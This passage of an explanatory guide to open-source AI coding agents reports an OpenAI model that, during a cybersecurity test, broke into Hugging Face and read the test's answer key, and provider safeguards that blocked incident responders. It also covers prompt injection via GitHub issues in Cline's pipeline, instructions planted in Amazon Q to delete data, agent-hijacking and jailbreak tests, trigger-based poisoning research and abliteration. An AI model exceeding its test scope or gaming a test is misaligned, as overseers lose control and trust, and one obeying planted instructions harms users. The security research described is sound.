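3. Look at how the project earns money. According to AI Engineer's *OpenCode*, Anomaly reported about 160,000 subscribers in July 2026, worth $18 million a year. That is $9.38 each per month, which fits the $10 price of OpenCode's cheaper plan. Selling model access brought in another $31 to 33 million a year at June's rate. These are revenues, and much of the money presumably goes to the companies that run the models. Income makes a sudden closure less likely, but it also gives Anomaly a reason to favour the models it sells. Roo Code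 had paid services too, and closed anyway.

4. Count the people who contributed recently. The totals in the table include everyone who ever took part, and the two services that produced them may count differently. OpenCode's *The open source AI coding agent* gives 950 contributors, while the Agentic AI Foundation credits goose with 4,280 from 914 organisations. A better measure is how many people had changes accepted in the past three months, and what share came from the busiest one. The backlog is informative as well. Ecosyste.ms counted 6,778 open issues for OpenCode in June, roughly seven for every contributor.

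5. Check how often releases appear. Goose was at version 1.37 when Jones (2026), in *goose Doubles Down on Open in Latest Two Releases*, described it on 9 June, and Releasebot's *goose Release Notes* (2026) lists 1.61.1 on 26 November. Frequent releases bring fixes sooner, but few users can review one every week. Version numbers can also mislead. Amplifying's *OpenCode* points out that OpenCode 2 has a new package name, `@opencode/cli`, so a team that keeps updating the old `opencode-ai` package stays on version 1.

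6. Read the published security advisories and compare the date of each report with the date of the fix. An empty list may only mean that nobody has looked.

OpenCode did badly on the last check in early 2026. The program used to start a small web server with no password on the user's machine, and other programs or a website open in the browser could use it to run commands. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) records that someone emailed the project about this on 17 November 2025 and got no response. The advisory came out eight weeks later, with a high severity rating and a fix in version 1.0.216. A maintainer posting as thdxr admitted that "we've done a poor job handling these security reports" and said the team was overwhelmed and was arranging audits and a reward scheme. Users now have to turn the server on themselves.

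OpenCode threatens to ban people who submit AI-generated security reports, according to a copy of its security policy, because it receives more than it can review. The policy is understandable, but the person who reported this flaw had used Claude to analyse the code and write the report, and the flaw was real. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Cline, where a local server accepted connections from any website the developer visited.

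### Company and foundation ownership

Block gave goose to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, when the foundation opened on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed the MCP standard and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, so the foundation also hosts two of the formats that help teams change clients. The move took some months to complete. In April 2026, *goose repo and site migrating to aaif* (Neale, 2026) announced that the repository had moved from Block's GitHub account to a new one.

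The transfer removed some of Block's power over the project. Goose is now legally a series of LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation company whose policies cover the trademark. The core maintainers can change the governance rules by majority vote after a week of public discussion, but LF Projects must also approve the change. Block therefore can't sell the name to a competitor or archive the repository on its own, as the owners of Continue and Roo Code did with theirs.

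Block still has a good deal of influence through its staff. If the core maintainers reach a deadlock, goose's creator, Bradley Axen, decides, and the January report lists him as a Block employee. Under the rules, maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so someone who leaves Block can stay. The maintainers must also fill any vacancy within 30 days, but they may not find qualified volunteers. If Block gave its developers other work, goose would keep its name, repository and licence but might have too few people to maintain it.

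The foundation also depends on companies. Its top-tier members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), all of which sell coding assistants. Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists staff from Google and OpenAI. The presence of competitors would make it hard for any one member to take over goose, but none has much reason to fund a free rival to its own product.

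Company ownership has practical advantages. Anomaly can pay people to work on OpenCode full time and make decisions quickly. These advantages may matter more than a neutral owner if a team could replace the tool in an afternoon. A company that builds its own product on an agent has a stronger reason to choose a project owned by a foundation, because it has more to lose from a change of owner.

### Extension marketplaces

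Microsoft's terms allow people to install extensions from its marketplace only in Microsoft's own products, which excludes open-source editors such as VSCodium and Void, as well as Cursor. The licences of some Microsoft extensions contain the same restriction. In April 2025, Microsoft's C/C++ extension stopped working in Cursor, and users had to switch to other tools for C and C++.

The main alternative is Open VSX, a registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation and open to any editor. Developers have to publish there separately. Cline does, but some other extensions are missing or out of date. Volunteers uploaded some of the Open VSX copies, so users should check the publisher's name before installing. A team that plans to leave VS Code should first look up every extension it depends on. Terminal tools such as OpenCode and Aider avoid the problem because they don't need an editor's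 marketplace.

### Two tampered releases

A healthy project can still ship a bad release. In December 2025 Cline set up an automated job in which Claude read each new GitHub issue and could run commands. Anyone can open an issue, so a stranger could write one containing instructions to Claude. The job had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared stored files with the nightly job that held the publishing keys and released new versions.

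The security researcher Adnan Khan found this weakness and reported it on 1 January 2026. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) admits that the company did nothing about the report until Khan made the problem public on 9 February. Cline then removed the job within half an hour and began replacing its keys. But staff deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry where many developers get terminal tools, and the npm page they used to check showed no active keys.

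Someone used the remaining key on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's terminal tool. The program was unchanged from the previous release, except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reports about eight hours of exposure and rates the severity as low. ThreatCluster's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines* (2026) reports more than 4,000 downloads. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

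Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, and cancelled the key. It has since stopped using long-lived npm keys, and each release now includes a signed record of the source code and the automated job that produced it. Cline says OpenClaw posed no security risk. That seems too lenient, since few people would want an agent on their computer that they didn't know about, and the intruder could have used the key to publish something much worse.

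The second case involves another open-source extension, this one from a large company. The VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, had nearly a million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025). On 13 July 2025 an outsider changed the extension's public repository, adding instructions for the assistant to delete data. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to an access key in Amazon's build system that had more permissions than it needed. The build system then automatically included the change in version 1.84.0.

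A syntax error stopped the added code from running. Amazon replaced the key, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0. It also told customers to remove 1.84.0 from any forks, since a fork would contain the same malicious code. In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS described an "attempted" modification that did not affect users. Two days later it acknowledged that customers had received the malicious code. A customer who read only the first notice could have left the code in place.

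### Whether public source makes a tool safer

Outsiders can examine more of an open-source tool than of a closed one, and supporters of open source argue that this lets outsiders find faults the owner has missed. These cases partly support that argument. The OpenCode report cites specific lines of source code. Khan could study Cline's automated jobs because Cline published them, and Amazon's first notice credits security researchers with reporting the change to its repository.

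But finding a fault only helps if someone responds, and OpenCode and Cline both left a correct report unanswered for more than a month. Amazon responded faster to a later flaw, which let its assistant run commands hidden in a project's settings. The company learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May (SC Media, 2026). Amazon's extension is also open source, so the difference probably has more to do with the company's security staff than with the licence.

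Public source code also did not prevent either tampered release. Even a full reading of Cline's repository on 17 February would not have revealed the tampering, because the intruder changed the package and not the source. In Amazon's case, the malicious code was publicly visible but still reached customers. Neither incident did serious damage, because one intruder added something fairly harmless and the other made a mistake.

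We can't judge from either case how closed products compare. Their vendors also hold publishing keys and run automated builds, and outsiders are less likely to notice when something goes wrong. A short list of known incidents at a closed vendor is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Protective settings

1. Install an exact version. For example, `npm install -g cline@2.4.0` installs that version, whereas the same command without a number installs whatever is newest. Turn off automatic updates in the client and, for extensions, in the editor. Then record the version the team has approved.

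2. Wait before updating. A delay of one day would have avoided Cline's bad release. Amazon's took longer to come to light, but two weeks would have covered it, since only ten days passed between the malicious change and the first notice. pnpm, an alternative to npm, can enforce a delay through its setting `minimumReleaseAge`, which counts minutes, so two weeks is 20,160. Make an exception for urgent security fixes. A team that waited two weeks for OpenCode 1.0.216 would have spent them with a serious flaw that everyone could read about.

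3. Block installation scripts where possible. The npm option `--ignore-scripts` would have stopped Cline 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw. Some packages need their scripts to work, so try this on a spare machine first.

4. Check the signed record of where a release came from, if the project provides one. This would expose a package like Cline 2.3.0, which did not come from the project's own build. It would not have exposed Amazon's, because Amazon's official system built that release from the official repository.

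5. Limit what the agent may do. Refuse access to password files and require approval for commands that use the network. Goose lets users block particular files and actions with rules that, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, also work in other clients that support the same standard. Be careful with unfamiliar projects. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that the later Amazon flaw took effect only if the user agreed to trust the project's folder, which many people do without thinking.

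6. Run the agent in an isolated environment. OpenCode's security policy states that its approval prompts exist to keep users informed and do not isolate the agent, and it recommends a container or a virtual machine. With Docker, a common container program, `docker run --rm -it -v "$PWD":/work -w /work image-name` starts a container that can see the current folder but not the rest of the user's files. Give it a model key with a spending limit, and no keys for publishing software or managing servers. The container can still reach the internet unless the user restricts it. The agent can also change anything in the shared folder, so review its changes before running the code outside the container.

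## Who decides how the model behaves

An open-source client gives users control of the harness, its permissions and the text it adds to each request, but not of the model. A developer can read all of OpenCode's source code without learning why a Claude model refuses a task or behaves differently than it did last month.

The company that trains a model makes many small decisions about its behaviour. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes some of those decisions for Composer 2, Cursor's own coding model. Cursor trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. When the team noticed unwanted habits, such as long reasoning in code comments, it sometimes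 added new rewards.

Cursor also decided how much effort the model should put into a task. The score included a penalty of

((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

where *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. If *k* is 1 and *q* is 2, for example, the penalty is *x*/(1 + *x*). Going from one unit of work to two then adds 0.17 to the penalty, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly but keep working on hard ones. A user who wants more checking on easy tasks can ask for it in the instructions, but can't change the training.

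### Versions and retirement

The provider of a closed model also decides when it changes. Many providers offer both a general model name, which they switch to newer versions, and a dated name, which stays on one version until they retire it. The dated name suits teams that need consistent results, although the provider can still change the filters and serving software around that version. When the provider retires the model, every customer must switch to another and retest their prompts.

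Governments can interrupt access too. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that a user could get around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards.

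Users who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep or retrain their copy, and nobody can remotely change what it refuses to do. Researchers can study it without a provider's filters. But users inherit the developer's choices of training data and rewards, which are usually undisclosed. They also have to find and install improvements themselves, because any fault remains until they replace or retrain the model.

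### Composer 2 and Kimi

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as evidence of its own research, without mentioning that it had started from another company's model. Within hours, a developer called Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and saw a model identifier ending in `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The identifier pointed to Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, with "rl" for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon did the same for Composer 2.

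Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), he said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that Cursor should have named Kimi at the start. Cursor's technical report does name Kimi. According to the report, the company chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. The report describes the data for the next stage of training only as a large "code-dominated data mix".

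Robinson's figure doesn't measure how much of Composer's behaviour comes from Moonshot. A habit from the original training might survive a lot of further training, or a short final stage might remove it. Finding out requires testing the finished model.

The licence caused a second argument. Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence, and WhyOps, a technology blog, reports that products earning more than $20 million a month must display the model's name prominently. The blog estimated Cursor's revenue at $167 million a month. Moonshot's head of pretraining publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence, but Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said it used Kimi through an "authorized commercial partnership" with the hosting company Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). That agreement may have had different terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor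 broke the licence.

Users learned which model they had from a label Cursor left in the traffic. An open client would make such a label easier to see but wouldn't prove it accurate, because the server can run any model under any name. A customer who cares about the base model can ask the vendor to name it in the contract and give notice of changes. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi's weights, and DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the model's additional training data as undisclosed.

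### US government tests of Chinese models

Knowing a model's origin helps only if someone has tested how it behaves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025 it compared three from DeepSeek with four American models.

CAISI measured how often planted instructions could take over an agent, an attack called agent hijacking. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), R1-0528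 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. CAISI also found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. A team that tests a model only in English could therefore miss behaviour that its Chinese-speaking users will see.

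DeepSeek's result was not typical of every Chinese or open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI collected 31 published hijacking attacks and, for each situation, hid the most effective one in an email, a calendar event or a document. None of the attacks it used hijacked GLM-5.2, a newer model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI then used software to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

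These evaluations warrant careful reading. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and the government has told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI. Some tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. In the hijacking and safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, but left the American providers' filters on. The results fairly reflect what users of each would get, but they don't compare the models alone.

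CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 on ability and cost, but none on hijacking or censorship. A team considering the model can't tell from these results whether DeepSeek has fixed its 2025 problems in those two areas.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a test for a less obvious problem that would matter more to programmers: whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

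The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the model's opening instructions. One version told the model that it was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, which had nothing to do with the task. They sent every combination five times, which made

50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250

requests to each model they tested. Another language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and the automatic grader identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

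DeepSeek's answers had vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of cases when the instructions were plain, and severe vulnerabilities in 27.2 per cent when they mentioned Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases. CrowdStrike could read the model's reasoning, which often contained a full plan for the task just before the refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so it could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers and conclude that the refusals came from the model.

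The increase in vulnerable code is less certain than the refusals. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 answers, compared with about 48 for the plain version. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the plain one, so three or four such gaps would probably appear by chance, and it doesn't say whether it allowed for this. However, it found significant increases for several related subjects, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a pattern that chance doesn't explain well.

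In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz describes four attempts to reproduce the result, including a smaller copy of CrowdStrike's test and a set of 282 coding prompts graded by conventional security software. None found a noticeable difference between sensitive and neutral subjects.

This doesn't refute CrowdStrike either. The smaller replication had only 100 answers for each subject, too few to detect an eight-point increase reliably. Its grader also marked about 85 per cent of answers as vulnerable even without a sensitive subject, which left little room for an increase. CrowdStrike also left out details that a replication might need, gersonkroiz points out, and the people repeating the work had no security background.

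CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, and that this affected its code. Closed models can have political leanings too, and *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses DeepSeek alongside Grok, a closed model. Outsiders would find it harder to trace the cause in a closed model because they can't run it without the provider's filters and instructions.

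### Poison that works only when diluted

Someone could also plant hidden behaviour deliberately, by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that testing a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone can miss the danger completely.

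The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One copy, the teacher, was told to answer only in German and then continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers, but a model's output can carry faint statistical traces of its other tendencies, which a second copy of the same model can pick up in training.

A student model trained on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

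Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can link German to either, and linking it to the task takes a smaller change. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the German never appears. The clean lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their formula, the share of the teacher's behaviour that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

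*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and *q* at 1, the formula gives 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 per cent after adding 100,000 clean ones. They chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the close match with the experiment is not independent evidence for it.

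Another of their experiments is closer to programming. The poisoned examples were answers that cheated on a stated test of quality, under an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent, but it was only 4.5 per cent under an ordinary instruction, so a safety test without the special instruction would have found almost nothing. These are the highest rates each run reached, so the finished models may have behaved somewhat better.

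The experiments used small models and purpose-built data. Most used a form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that changes only a small set of added parameters, and Clarke and colleagues did not test the original training of a large model. In the German experiment, the effect needed about 500 poisoned examples and disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. The researchers mixed both kinds of data in one training run, so their results don't show that a company's own clean code could activate poison already inside a downloaded model. But a team that fine-tunes a model on data from several sources should test the model trained on the full mixture, even if each source looked harmless alone.

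### What access to the weights can reveal

People who have the weights can establish some facts with certainty. They can use a checksum to confirm that a file matches the one the developer published, and scan the file for ordinary malicious code packed in with the weights. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights for signs that one model came from the other, which would have exposed Composer 2's origin if Cursor had published the model's weights.

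Researchers can also run better experiments when they have access to a model's weights. They can run the model as often as they like without the developer knowing, read reasoning that a provider might hide, and measure the model's internal activity as it answers. Some have built detectors that find certain kinds of backdoors in test models, mostly backdoors planted for the research.

No current method can examine a large model's weights and certify that it has no hidden behaviour. Testing can't do this either, because there are too many possible triggers. If a trigger were a pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, trying all 100 million pairs at one a second would take more than three years. A tester would also need to recognise the bad behaviour, and a subtle security flaw is much harder to spot than an answer in German.

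Users of a closed model have the same uncertainty and fewer ways to reduce it. The provider can inspect the training data and the weights, but customers have to rely on what it publishes or on the outside testers it gives access to. For either kind of model, the practical defence is to treat the code it writes as untrusted, have a person review it, scan it for security flaws and limit what the agent can do.

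### Safeguards and the Hugging Face break-in

People who favour open models worry that a few companies can observe, restrict or alter the tools that programmers use to write most new software. People who favour closed models answer that someone has to detect misuse and correct faults, which nobody can do for weights that anyone can download. A break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, gave both sides evidence in July 2026.

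An autonomous agent entered Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later said that one of its models was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The model had been undergoing a cybersecurity test, and DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that it broke in and read the test's answer key.

Hugging Face's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 of an attacker's actions. They first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes Hugging Face's statement that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept passwords and the attacker's data in-house.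 Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready before they need it, SC Media reports.

Critics of closed models saw this as a clear case of a provider's rules stopping a company from investigating a crime against itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender". He has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company depends on open models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that restricting American models on work that Chinese models will do only makes the United States less competitive.

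The freedom that helped Hugging Face would help an attacker just as much. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved developing working attacks on software, although it refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. Users can remove even those refusals by altering the weights, a procedure called abliteration. A closed provider can suspend an account it notices preparing attacks and can fix a weak safeguard for every customer at once, but Z.ai can do neither for a downloaded copy. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged when it launched the next version, GLM-5.3, that it would lose control over how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

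Supporters of open weights can reply that central control has its own drawbacks and failures. Monitoring means reading customers' code, and is why Anthropic keeps Fable prompts. Central control also didn't stop OpenAI's model from attacking Hugging Face. The open models attackers use have so far been weaker than the best closed ones, though GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap only two months after GLM-5.2.

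OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These identity checks are meant to help defenders without helping everyone, since a provider that knows its customer is a security team can allow requests it would otherwise block. Registration probably suits an established company that signs up before an incident. It's less useful to a volunteer who maintains a popular library, has no employer to vouch for them and discovers an attack at the weekend. The provider also decides who counts as a defender, and the customer still has to send it the evidence.

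Z.ai temporarily restricted access to GLM-5.3, giving vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate it before releasing the weights to everyone under the MIT licence. This gave defenders a head start, but attackers could still use the model once the weights were released. Before then, the model's launch had already prompted Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, to warn publicly about such models, which compete with his company's own.

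The case for central control is stronger for the most dangerous security work, where a single release could help many attackers and can't be reversed. It is much weaker for ordinary programming, including routine security fixes, where a refusal mostly harms the person trying to fix the code. Providers have trouble filtering one without the other because both involve the same commands, and a local model is a reasonable backup for defenders who can't wait for approval.

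### Personal control and public accountability

A developer with a local model controls her own tool, but that control does little for people who depend on software that others write. They can't see which model wrote the code in a hospital's booking system, or whether anyone tested it. Public accountability would require independent tests with published results, and someone with a duty to respond to any faults found.

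Closed providers can respond to problems, but they choose most of what they disclose, and their contracts are with customers rather than the public. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone test it, but may publish nothing about its training and cannot repair copies already in use. The person who downloads and alters a model may be anonymous.

Government testing can fill part of this gap if it is prompt and public. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. During that time, companies were choosing whether to adopt the model.

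The process was much faster for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, with the weights due 11 days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test that found the model well below the latest leading systems at cyberattacks. The two governments could publish the results without Moonshot's permission, but they could not require the company to change the model.
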